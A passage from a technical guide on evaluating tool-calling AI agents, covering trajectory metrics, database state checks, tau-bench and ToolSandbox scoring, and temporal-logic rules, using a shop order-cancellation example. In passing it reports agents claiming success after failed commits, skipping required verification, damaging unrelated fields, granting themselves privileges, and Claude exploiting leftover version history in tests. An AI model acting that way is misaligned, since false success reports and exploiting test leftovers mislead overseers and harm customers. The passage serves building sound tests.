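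Precision falls when the agent makes extra calls, and recall falls when it leaves out expected ones. Run 2 has four calls, and three of them match the three expected calls. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/3, and its $F_1$ is about 0.86. Runs 3 and 4 each have two calls, both expected, so their precision is 1, their recall is 2/3 and their $F_1$ is 0.8.

These scores barely separate a correct run from two faulty ones. If the agent in run 2 had made one more harmless lookup, its precision would have dropped to 3/5 and its $F_1$ to 0.75, below the run that never cancelled the order and the run that skipped verification. $F_1$ gives a missing verification much the same weight as a superfluous lookup, so no $F_1$ threshold can reliably separate correct runs from faulty ones. The scores are more useful for tracking changes in an agent's behaviour over many runs than for deciding whether one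 run passes. However, if the reference contains only necessary calls, a recall below 1 means that the agent failed to make at least one of them correctly.

If a program allows extra arguments, its result can also depend on how it pairs recorded calls with expected ones. Suppose the shop had a search tool, and the reference listed one search with `status: "open"` and another with any arguments. If the agent searched once with `status: "open"` and once with `status: "shipped"`, a program that pairs each recorded call with the first expected call it fits might pair the "open" search with the one that allows any arguments. The "shipped" search would then have no match, although swapping the pairs would match both. Arora and colleagues found this greedy pairing in BFCL, agentevals and another library, DeepEval. AuditKIT instead searches for the largest possible set of pairs.

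### What developers can write today

Two open-source Python libraries cover most of these rules. One is agentevals, from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. It has four modes, called strict, unordered, superset and subset. By default, two calls count as equal only if their arguments are the same, but developers can change this for all tools or for particular ones. LangChain suggests strict mode for cases such as a policy lookup that must come before an authorisation. In the shop example, strict mode would ensure that verification comes first, but it would also fail run 2. The shop needs a rule that requires the same order but allows extra calls, and none of the four modes does this.

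That rule appears in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the documentation for part of the Pydantic Evals library, as the `in_order` setting of an evaluator called `TrajectoryMatch`. It returns an $F_1$ score based on the longest sequence of calls that the run and the reference share in order, so run 2 gets 0.86 instead of a pass. It also compares only tool names, and a run that cancelled order A71 by mistake could score 1. Arguments have their own evaluator. A developer could test the cancellation like this:

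```python
evaluators=[
    ToolCorrectness(
        expected_tools=['verify_customer', 'cancel_order'],
        allow_extra=True,
    ),
    ArgumentCorrectness(
        tool_name='cancel_order',
        expected_arguments={'order_id': 'A17'},
    ),
    MaxToolCalls(max_calls=8),
]
```

The first evaluator requires both tools and permits others, the second checks the order number, and the third guards against the agent looking the order up 50 times. Together they give the right verdict on all four runs. They take a few minutes to write and call no language model, so a team can run them on every test. They also depend on some easily overlooked defaults. `ArgumentCorrectness` inspects only the first call to a tool, so it would miss a later cancellation of A18. `ToolCorrectness` sensibly ignores calls that ended in an error, but a tool that returns "cannot cancel, already shipped" as an ordinary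 result would probably still count as successful. If the team has switched off the recording of arguments, `ArgumentCorrectness` fails the run, which is misleading unless somebody reads the reason it gives, whereas AuditKIT leaves such a run unscored.

### Valid routes that the reference leaves out

A reference trace records one way of doing the task, usually the first its author thought of. In the shop, the lookup in run 1 is optional. An agent that skipped it, verified Dana and cancelled A17 would meet the shop's standard, but four of the five rules in the table would fail it. Only the subset rule would pass it. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this failure "trajectory lock-in". *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents in simulated environments, gives two causes: agents can make independent read-only calls in different orders, and a parameter such as `limit`, the maximum number of results,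 can vary without making a run wrong. The reference itself can also be wrong, and many of the sequences Gurram checked were. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million pairs of better and worse tool calls, warns that some of its "worse" calls may be valid alternatives or reflect an error in the reference.

Matching single argument values against a reference seems to cause fewer problems than matching whole routes. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of model judges that check arguments, reports a review of 100 values labelled as wrong from each of two datasets. In the two samples, 97 and 96 values were wrong, and only two in each could also have been correct. The paper also warns that a judge shown the reference value may reject another correct one, so replacing the matching code with a model doesn't necessarily prevent this error.

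One remedy is to list several acceptable sequences of tool calls. AuditKIT accepts such a list and scores the run against the sequence it fits best. Arora and colleagues call this score optimistic because the program picks the sequence after the run. The list also gets long quickly, since three lookups that can come in any order already give six sequences.

It is usually better to assert only the calls that matter. The division of actions into reads, communications and writes, which Cao and colleagues use, is a good guide to which ones those are. For Dana's request, a test could ignore every read except the verification and require two things:

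- The agent called `verify_customer` with the details that Dana gave, and the tool returned `verified: true`.
- The calls that change data consist of exactly one, `cancel_order` with order number A17.

This check passes runs 1 and 2 and the run without a lookup, fails runs 3 and 4, and catches the extra cancellation of A18. It needs the tool's result as well as the call, because an agent might verify, get `false` and cancel anyway. It still accepts a cancellation made before the verification, which a separate rule about order can exclude. It would also fail a correct run if the shop added a second tool that cancels orders and the agent used it. When several tools can produce the same outcome, checking the database makes more sense than listing the tools.

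### Arguments written in free text

Matching works well for order numbers and dates, but many tools take free text. If the shop gave its agent a help-page search, one run might send the query "return period electronics" and another "how long can I keep a laptop before sending it back". Both may find the right page. A test that compares these queries with an expected query has all the problems of comparing replies with an expected reply.

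*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts placeholders in the reference for arguments that have no single right text or that depend on the results of earlier steps, and leaves them out of the strict comparison. This prevents false failures, but a search for garden furniture would also pass when the agent needed the page on returns. A tester can still check the parts of the text that have a fixed form, such as the order number in an email. For a search, the test can check whether the results included the page on returns, which matters more than the query.

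Coding agents are the extreme case because much of their work goes through a single shell tool. Checking the tool's name reveals almost nothing about what the agent did, and the argument can be an entire program. An agent can read a short file with `cat README.md` or `head -n 500 README.md`, but a text comparison would treat these as different actions.

### The call as emitted and the call as executed

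With shell commands, the command that runs may also differ from the one in the trace. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. In the paper's terms, a call has intent-execution correspondence if the executed action is the one the model's call denotes, given the tool's description. A command passes through five hops. The harness packs up the arguments, a wrapper hands them to a shell, the shell parses them, the operating system passes them to a program, and the program parses them again. If $a$ is the intended action and $r_i$ is the action that arrives at hop $i$, the first divergence is the smallest $i$ with $r_i \neq a$.

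Rerunning thousands of recorded commands would have been unsafe, so Yang and colleagues kept each harness's way of launching a command but replaced the program that would execute it with one that only reports what it received. They compared the parsed structure of the sent and received commands, much as BFCL does with calls. Comparing the commands as plain text wrongly marked 15 of 35 unchanged commands as changed.

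The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Windows. Of these calls, 7,491 went through Claude Code's Bash tool and contained embedded blocks of text, pairs of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. The tool changed 902 of them (12.0 percent) by merging backslash pairs or cutting the command short. Commands that were cut short failed with an error, but of 663 calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7 percent) did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

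The 12 percent applies to a narrow group of calls. Of all 47,828 calls, including those through Windows PowerShell, 1,199 (2.5 percent) changed in the replay. The operating system matters even more. On Linux, commands that a harness passed to the shell as an argument always arrived unchanged, including those in 161,214 Codex calls from two outside developers. Changes on Linux came from harnesses that typed commands into an interactive shell or rewrote them first.

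When a command is altered before it reaches the shell or program, the trace doesn't show the change, because it doesn't record what was received. In one experiment on Windows, 13 models each had to commit code with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 failed runs the agent reported success. A check on the emitted command would have passed these runs. The opposite mistake, blaming the model for a failure caused by the launch, is also common. In the production sessions, 426 Bash calls failed with a parsing error, and in 306 of them the model's command had been valid until the launch altered it. When a model judge read the traces of 102 such failures, it attributed 97 to the model, although 56 of them were due to the launch according to human labels and execution evidence.

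A test should therefore record each call twice, once as the model emitted it and once as the tool received it. The message list that agentevals reads has only the emitted version. For a tool like `cancel_order`, a line at the start of the function can log the values it receives. Shell tools need a probe like the one Yang and colleagues used. If the emitted call is wrong, the model made the mistake. If the emitted call is right but the received one is wrong, the software between them caused the error, and rewording the agent's instructions won't help.

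For an order number such as A17, the two records will nearly always agree. Yang and colleagues sent 20 values full of quotes, backslashes and line breaks to four servers that take structured arguments, and on each operating system only one of the four changed any of them. Shell launches can alter far more values and can change which model looks better. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more of 135 chained tasks than Hermes-3 with direct structured calls, but two fewer than Hermes-3 when the calls went through one of the PowerShell launches. A team choosing a model for Windows users should compare models on Windows, using the harness it intends to ship.

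## Checking the state that a run leaves behind

A state check examines what the agent's calls changed rather than the calls themselves. If order A17 has the status "cancelled" in the shop's database, the cancellation happened, whichever tool the agent used and whatever it wrote afterwards. The test puts the environment into a known starting state, the agent runs, and the test compares the resulting state with the one the task should have produced. Testers usually compare by hash, by difference or by predicate.

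### Hashes, differences and predicates

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, and different data almost never give the same string. The tester runs the correct calls on a fresh copy of the database to produce the expected state. The tester then writes out each database in full, in a fixed order, and compares the hashes of the two. This single comparison covers every table, so an unwanted cancellation of A18 changes the hash just as a missing cancellation of A17 does. However, a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business cases that addresses this by first detecting a disagreement and then listing the fields that differ.

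A difference compares the database before the run with the database after it, row by row. Let $B$ and $A$ be a table before and after, and let $k(x)$ be the primary key of row $x$, the field that identifies it. The changes are then

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \{x \in A : k(x) \notin k(B)\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = \{x \in B : k(x) \notin k(A)\},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : x \in B,\; x' \in A,\; k(x) = k(x'),\; x \neq x'\}.$$

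For run 1, the first two sets are empty and the third contains one pair, the old and new versions of A17. For run 3, all three are empty.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) scores 224 tasks this way, in replicas of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. For each expected change, the task's author specifies the type (added, deleted or updated), the table, the field values and the number of rows. A run fails if it makes any other change, except to fields the author has set the check to ignore.

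A predicate is a condition on selected fields, such as "the status of A17 is cancelled". It is quick to write and allows any variation in the fields it leaves out, but it also misses any damage to them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a task on which three models caused 20 cases of damage. In 18 of them, the agent left the status field alone and edited something else, such as a description or closing notes. The benchmark's goal check, which tested the status, scored all 18 runs as successes.

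### A predicate set for Dana's request

A tester can avoid this by adding predicates about what must stay the same. In the following check, `before` and `after` are copies of the shop's database, and `changed_fields` lists the fields in which two versions of a row differ:

```python
old, new = before["orders"], after["orders"]

# no order was added or deleted
assert new.keys() == old.keys()

# A17 is cancelled, and nothing else about it changed
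assert new["A17"]["status"] == "cancelled"
assert changed_fields(old["A17"], new["A17"]) <= {"status", "updated_at"}

# no other order changed
assert all(new[k] == old[k] for k in old if k != "A17")

# no customer record changed
assert after["customers"] == before["customers"]
```

Runs 1 and 2 pass, and run 3 fails because A17 still has the status "processing". A run that also cancelled A18 fails the fourth assertion. Run 4 is a false pass.

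Only one of the five assertions checks the goal. The other four limit what the agent may change, and deciding on those limits often takes most of the effort. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies unauthorised changes during ordinary tasks, lists what a test author has to decide: which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether it may send a notification, and whether a related object in another tool is part of the request. Agent-Diff's rule saves some of this effort because it forbids all changes by default, whereas predicates allow any change to a table that the test author forgets.

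The state may include more than rows. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares users' permissions, settings and data-retention rules as well as the data, since an agent can do harm by granting itself a privilege. Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged each database and confirmed that their comparison detected the damage. A shop could do the same in a few minutes by cancelling A18 manually and confirming that the check fails.

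A check of the final state also needs to compare the types of stored values. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, describes a run in which the agent reported success and the stored value looked right but had the wrong type. A number stored as text can look correct on screen and still break the next program that tries to add it up. Normalising values before comparing them, which helps with arguments, can therefore hide a real fault in the state.

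### How tau-bench and its successors score state

Tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark published in 2024, checks the final database by comparing hashes. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. After the conversation, the checker hashes the agent's database, resets the data, executes the reference calls and hashes the result. A run passes if the two hashes match and the agent's messages contain any strings the task requires. The task author still has to write the reference calls, but only their effect on the database counts, so an agent can make extra lookups or work in a different order. A hash of the whole database also changes when unrelated data changes, although Pysklo and colleagues criticise tau-bench for overlooking such changes.

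A mistake in the reference still makes the expected state wrong. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's agent leaderboard, 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification.

The second version, tau2-bench, kept the database comparison and added other methods. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five possible criteria, of which each task uses a subset:

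- the database comparison
- required information in the agent's messages
- assertions about the final state
- assertions in plain language about the conversation
- a check that every call in the reference solution occurred

They also added a telecom domain, in which the simulated customer has a phone and can change its settings when the agent asks. Its tasks are graded only by assertions about the final state. They built the tasks from small parts, each with three kinds of function. In one part, an initialisation function turns on airplane mode, which cuts off the customer's mobile data. A solution function turns airplane mode off, and an assertion function checks whether the service is connected. Combining 15 groups of such parts gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program verified that each task's assertions hold after the full solution and that the task remains unsolved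 until then, so an agent that does nothing can't pass.

Assertions suit this kind of task because a phone can be in many acceptable states once the data connection works. But they don't detect side effects unless somebody writes an assertion for them, so the criticism by Pysklo and colleagues applies more to the telecom tasks than to the original ones.

The current version is tau3-bench, released in March 2026. Harbor's page for running the benchmark, *tau3-bench*, lists 375 tasks about airlines, retail, telecom and banking. The banking tasks require the agent to find the right policy in a collection of 698 documents. Sierra, which develops the benchmark, states in its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, that success on these tasks still depends on making the right updates to the simulated database, not on how convincing the conversation sounds. The release also corrected wrong expected actions and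 ambiguities in the older tasks, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. At release the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks, but newer models have come out since.

### Checkpoints during the run

A run's final state doesn't show actions that the agent took and later undid. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by saving a copy of every database at each turn. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 simulated tools, which are small enough that saving the copies takes few resources. Each scenario lists milestones, which are events that must occur, and sometimes minefields, which are events that must not.

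In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The cellular setting changes to "on".
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

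The program compares each milestone with each saved turn and computes a similarity between 0 and 1. Different columns can use different measures, such as equality for the phone number and word overlap for the text. The program then looks for the assignment $f$ of milestones to turns that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity:

$$\text{score} = \left(\max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, s_{f(i)})\right) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{no minefield matched}]$$

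Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th of $m$ milestones and $s_{f(i)}$ is the saved turn assigned to it. Matching a minefield reduces the whole score to 0. Lu and colleagues use minefields mostly for impossible tasks. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that returns it. The agent could only call the tool that calculates time differences by inventing a time, so any call to that tool is the minefield.

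The average gives partial credit, so it helps developers see how far an agent got, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a run was acceptable. Suppose the shop had three milestones: verify Dana, look up the order, and set A17 to "cancelled". Run 4 would meet two of them and score 0.67. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which still used ToolSandbox in October 2026, counts any score above 0.55 as a success, so run 4 would pass. A tester who wants to make verification compulsory must require that milestone separately. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not address compulsory authentication or confirmation.

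Milestones also take a lot of work to write. One expert wrote each scenario, another attempted the task by hand, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. The authors say this work requires deep knowledge of the tools and limits how far the benchmark can grow.

### Grading the outcome or the route

Tests that require an exact sequence of steps reject other valid routes, so Anthropic concludes in its guide that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Pysklo and colleagues add that matching the expected sequence doesn't guarantee that the agent made the intended change.

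Run 4 leaves exactly the same database as run 1, so no comparison of final states can tell them apart, however careful it is. In one experiment, described in the section on where the expected behaviour comes from, about 60 percent of faulty runs had faults that did not show in the final state.

Ignoring how an agent reached the final state can also change which model ranks higher. Cao and colleagues recalculated tau-bench's retail scores, counting a run as successful only if their judge found no violation in it. GPT-5 fell from 79 to 58 percent, Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61 to 27 and Mistral-Large-3 from 68 to 16, which put Mistral behind Kimi instead of ahead. The violations include false statements to the customer and skipped steps.

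Not every broken rule should fail a test. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for violations in tau2-bench runs with perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 violations, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In another 11, it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Sending a message alongside a tool call probably harms nobody, but an arithmetic error could cost a customer money.

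Supporters of state checks and route checks disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's own example of a refund test requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, and few supporters of route checks would insist on one exact sequence. Whether a test should require a step depends on the step's purpose. A refund test should require verification, because it protects customers from strangers who know an order number, but not the lookup, which only helps the agent do its job.

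Comparing final states also misses failed attempts. If an agent tries to cancel a stranger's order and the system refuses, the database doesn't change. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* therefore counts destructive commands whether or not they succeeded, which requires a log of the calls.

Sometimes a developer can make the tools record the agent's route in the state. If `verify_customer` wrote a row with the order number, the result and the time, the database would lack that row after run 4, and a state check would catch the fault. This requires changing the tool, but many businesses want such a record anyway.

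### Tasks in which nothing should change

Suppose order A17 has already shipped and the shop doesn't cancel shipped orders. The agent should look up the order, refuse to cancel it and explain why, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. An agent that crashes on the first message also leaves the state unchanged, so it would pass a test that checks only the final state.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38 percent of airline tasks and 6 percent of retail tasks in tau-bench, as it then stood, were deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that could not be changed. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35 percent.

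ToolSandbox shows a similar effect with models from 2024. On tasks that lacked a necessary tool, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o 42.0, although over all tasks Mistral-7B scored only 29.8 and GPT-4o 73.0. Mistral-7B often failed to call any tool, which happened to be correct on these tasks, and Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect.

An easy precaution is to run the whole suite with an agent that does nothing. Each task it passes needs a further requirement. For the shipped order, the test could require a call to `get_order` and a reply saying that the order has shipped. It also helps to pair each such task with one in which the agent should act, such as cancelling an order that hasn't shipped. Anthropic recommends testing both when a behavior should occur and when it shouldn't, because testing only one encourages agents to overdo it.

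Read-only tasks have the same problem in a milder form. If Dana only asks when the kettle will arrive, a state check can confirm that the agent changed nothing, but the test also has to check the agent's reply for the delivery date. Checking the reply can also let bad answers pass. Zhu and colleagues found that tau-bench graded 2 percent of its airline tasks and 3.6 percent of its retail tasks by looking for text from the database in the answer, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass them.

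*OfficePrism* avoids this problem for some tasks by making a change depend on what the agent reads, so that a mistake in reading or reasoning leaves a wrong value in the database. The shop could use a request such as "cancel the kettle if it won't arrive by Friday". An agent that misreads the date could then wrongly cancel or keep the order.

### Fields that differ between correct runs

Two correct runs rarely leave identical databases. If each order has an `updated_at` field, run 1 might write 10:02:17 and run 2 might write 10:02:31. Both runs would then fail a test that hashes the database with this field included and compares the result with the hash of a reference made an hour earlier. New rows often get random identifiers, which cause the same problem. The test can keep the clock and the random numbers fixed, or leave these fields out of the comparison.

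Free-text fields are harder to check. If `cancel_order` also stored a reason, one agent might write "customer changed her mind" and another "no longer wanted". Both are acceptable, but their hashes differ, so comparing hashes has the same problem as comparing replies. A tester can require only that the field isn't empty, use a looser measure (as ToolSandbox does for messages), or use a model to judge the text.

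Ignoring such fields everywhere would be a mistake, because in *No Task Fails Every Time* most of the damage was in descriptions and notes, the fields a tester would want to leave out. A safer rule is to ignore the reason only on order A17, where the agent is supposed to write one, and compare it exactly on every other order.

Some tasks also have several correct outcomes. Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires the expected result to include every state that a successful run could reach, but a single hash can match only one. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench runs in which the agent took a legitimate alternative that the task's author had overlooked. The database comparison rejected the alternative even though the plain-language assertions accepted it. The section on errors in checks covers how often state checks fail good runs.

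### An environment that can be reset

Checking the final state depends on starting every run from the same state. If run 1 has already cancelled A17, the next agent finds nothing to do and passes anyway. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own section of a PostgreSQL database, filled from a template, so that many runs can happen at the same time without affecting one another.

Resetting the database isn't always enough. Anything else the agent can read, including files, caches and logs, also has to return to its starting state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

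A company usually can't reset an outside service, and sent emails can't be taken back, so tests usually use a stand-in that records the agent's requests. Pysklo and colleagues built replicas of services from their public documentation and compared the replicas' behaviour with that of the real services. Building a replica is manageable because it only has to behave like the original for the requests that occur in the tasks, but an agent that makes an unexpected request may get an unrealistic response. Tests that use the live service can break when the service changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer.

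Checking the state can also change it. When tau-bench's checker resets the database and executes the reference calls, it doesn't restore the agent's data afterward. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the checker hashes the agent's final database before resetting it. But *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports on a harness that scored runs again after each session ended, when the database held the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The harness recorded a success rate of 94.3 percent over 4,320 runs, while replaying the agents' recorded calls on a clean database gave 65.5 percent. The correction lowered the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

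The successor, tau2-bench, avoids the problem by replaying both the agent's calls and the reference calls in new environments. But a tool that returns the current time gives a different result when replayed. A tool that reports an error may or may not have saved a change first, so a replay can produce a state that the agent's run never reached. If the data are small enough, it is simpler to copy the database as soon as the agent stops and run every check on the copy.

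## Checking the order of steps with temporal rules

A state check can't distinguish run 4 from run 1. A reference trace can, but it also fixes the position of optional calls such as the lookup. A temporal rule constrains only the steps whose order matters. The shop's rule, "no cancellation before verification", lets the agent make its other calls in any order.

Testers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying agents. LTL describes executions that never end, but an agent's run does end, so testers use a version for finite traces, called LTL$_f$. Regular expressions over tool names are an alternative and can express more than LTL$_f$. However, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal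 Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that they have no direct way to write "not" or to join two rules with "and", which rules about order need all the time.

### Four operators

In this section, an event is one completed tool call with its arguments and result, and a run has events 1 to $n$. Four statements about an event are enough for the shop:

- $v$: the agent called `verify_customer` for A17 and got `verified: true`
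- $g$: the agent called `get_order` for A17
- $c$: the agent called `cancel_order` for A17
- $d$: the agent called `cancel_order` for any other order

The operators turn these into rules about the whole run. The definitions in the table follow *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026). The letters $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any statement or rule, $\neg$ means "not" and $\to$ means "if … then".

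| Operator | Holds at event $i$ if | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Next, $X\varphi$ | there is an event $i+1$, and $\varphi$ holds there | $G(c \to Xg)$: the agent looks the order up immediately after cancelling it |
| Always, $G\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at event $i$ and at every later event | $G\neg d$: the agent never cancels another order |
| Eventually, $F\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at event $i$ or at some later event | $Fc$: the agent cancels A17 at some point |
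| Until, $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at event $i$ or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every event from $i$ up to that one | $\neg c\,U\,v$: the agent doesn't cancel A17 until it has verified the customer |

A run satisfies a rule if the rule holds at event 1. Fu and colleagues use the same four operators to check agents' tool calls in their security benchmark.

Run 1 ends with the cancellation, so there is no next event and $Xg$ is false there. The rule in the first row would therefore correctly fail run 1. With a variant called weak next, which counts as true at the last event, the rule would pass run 1. The shop doesn't require a lookup after a cancellation, so neither version belongs in its tests. "Next" rarely suits agents, because one harmless extra call in between breaks the rule.

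"Until" has a similar catch, because $\neg c\,U\,v$ requires a verification to happen. If Dana only asks how heavy the kettle is, the agent needs neither call, and the rule would fail a correct run. The weak until, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, removes this requirement. It holds if $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds or if $\varphi$ holds to the end of the run. *Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)*, a documentation page for an agent-testing tool, gives this as the reason why the tool's `must_call_before` rule uses the weak version. The shop's rule is then

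$$\neg c \; W \; v.$$

### The rule applied to the four runs

A program can check this rule one event at a time by tracking what remains to be checked, a method called progression. If the next event is $v$, the run has satisfied the rule and nothing remains to be checked. If it is $c$, the run has broken the rule. After any other event, the program checks the same rule against the rest of the run.

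Winkler and colleagues distinguish four verdicts that a program can give on a rule during a run. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if nothing the agent does later can change the result. It is currently satisfied or currently violated if that would be the result if the run stopped now, but the agent's later actions could change it. The table shows the verdicts for "no cancellation before verification".

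| Run | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 | After event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_customer`: permanently satisfied | unchanged | unchanged | – |
| 2 | `verify_customer`: permanently satisfied | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 | `verify_customer`: permanently satisfied | unchanged | – | – |
| 4 | `get_order`: currently satisfied | `cancel_order`: permanently violated | – | – |

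The rule fails run 4, as it should, and passes run 2 despite the extra lookup. But it also passes run 3, because it only restricts cancellations and that run contains none. The agent would have passed even if it had skipped the verification or called no tools.

### Rules satisfied emptily

Logicians say that such a run satisfies the rule vacuously. For example, if no request ever arrives, the rule that every request must get an acknowledgement holds, and it would still hold if "acknowledgement" were replaced by anything else. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994.

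A second rule, $Fc$, corrects the result for run 3 by requiring the call. Runs 1 and 2 currently violate this rule after two events and permanently satisfy it after the third. Run 4 satisfies it after its second event. Run 3 still violates it when the run ends, so it fails. A test that uses both rules judges all four runs correctly.

The order rule, "no cancellation before verification", applies to everything the shop's agent does, so it can go into every test. $Fc$ only makes sense for tasks in which the agent should cancel A17. The order rule should count every attempt to cancel, including attempts that the system refuses, while $Fc$ should count only calls that returned the status "cancelled".

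If the agent cancels nothing in a suite of 50 runs, all 50 satisfy the order rule, but the team learns nothing about whether the agent verifies customers before cancelling. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers, which compare a system's design with temporal rules, routinely look for rules that hold only because their condition never occurs. Agent harnesses have no equivalent check, so such passes go unnoticed. A team can instead use a simple method from *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which turns a rule's condition into a second rule saying that the condition never occurs. In the shop example, the second rule is "the agent never calls `cancel_order`". If every run satisfies it, the suite hasn't tested the order rule.

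### Verdicts during the run and at its end

A harness can use some rules to stop an agent before it does harm, but can use others only to grade it afterwards. In run 4, a harness that checks each proposed call before executing it would detect at the second event that the cancellation breaks the rule, and could refuse to run the tool. A violation of $Fc$ is certain only when the run ends, because until then the agent could still cancel the order. If a rule sets a limit, such as "look the order up within three calls of verifying", a violation is certain as soon as the third call has passed without a lookup.

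Several rules together can become impossible to satisfy before any one of them is broken. Suppose the shop also forbade cancellations after a failed verification. Once a verification has failed, the agent can no longer satisfy both this rule and $Fc$, although it hasn't permanently broken either. To detect this, a monitor has to account for every way the run could continue. Monitors usually do this with a state machine built from all the rules in advance, which can take too long to build when the rules are large. Winkler and colleagues instead simplify the rules after each event and use a solver to check whether the rest can still be satisfied. Their method handled 18 percent more of their benchmark problems, but took about twice as long on those that both methods could handle. Testers who only grade finished runs don't need this check. The documentation page describes a plain Python checker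 as fast enough for traces of 5 to 100 turns.

### AgentLTL

The rules so far mention A17 by name. A rule for the whole shop has to cover any order, and the verification has to be for the same order as the cancellation. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a rule language that can express this. It records each call as a typed event $(n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$, with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. Rules can refer to any of these, and they can use "for all" and "there exists" over values that a program extracts from the trace. In this style, the shop's rule becomes

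$$\forall x \in D.\;\; \neg\,\text{cancel}(x) \; W \; \text{verified}(x),$$

where $D$ contains the order numbers that the agent passed to `cancel_order`. The checker collects these numbers, puts each in place of $x$ and evaluates the resulting rules separately. If the agent verified Dana for A17 and then cancelled both A17 and A18, the rule holds for A17 and fails for A18. A version that only asked for some verification before the first cancellation would have passed this run. If the agent cancelled nothing, $D$ is empty and the rule again holds emptily.

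The language also has ready-made conditions. For example, `Before(verify_customer, cancel_order)` is true only if both tools are called and the first call to `verify_customer` comes before the first call to `cancel_order`. It therefore fails runs 3 and 4, which suits Dana's request, but it would also fail a correct run in which the customer never asked for a cancellation. Because it compares only the first calls, it would miss the unverified cancellation of A18.

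Each rule gets a weight, and a run's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

Suppose the shop uses three rules with weights chosen for this example:

| Rule | Weight | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancellation before verification | 4 | satisfied | violated |
| The agent cancels A17 | 3 | violated | satisfied |
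| The agent calls `verify_customer` with Dana's details | 1 | satisfied | violated |

Run 3 scores $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$, run 4 scores $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$, and runs 1 and 2 score 1. The score depends on weights that the logic doesn't supply, and it gets less informative as the number of rules grows. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's tasks, the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that broke a single rule of weight 4 would still score 0.91, even if that rule protected customers from strangers. A compulsory step therefore needs a separate pass-or-fail check, as it does with ToolSandbox's average over milestones.

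### Right answers in the wrong order

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow templates, which include loops, branches and operations applied to every item in a list. The prompt describes the procedure, and the tools have meaningless names and do integer arithmetic. For example, `tool_a(i)` returns $(3i + 5) \bmod 7 + 1$. A program carries out each procedure, stores the answer and the sequence of calls, and derives the rules from that sequence. Each model did 360 runs per setting, with six trials of each template at each of five difficulty levels.

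The results in the table are percentages, except for $C$. "Global order" is the share of checks in which the whole expected sequence appeared in order, with extra calls allowed. In the "blocking" setting, the harness refused any call that definitely broke a rule and sent the agent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

| Model | Correct answers | Global order | $C$ | Correct answers with blocking | $C$ with blocking |
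|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9 | 62.2 | 0.909 | 84.2 | 0.896 |
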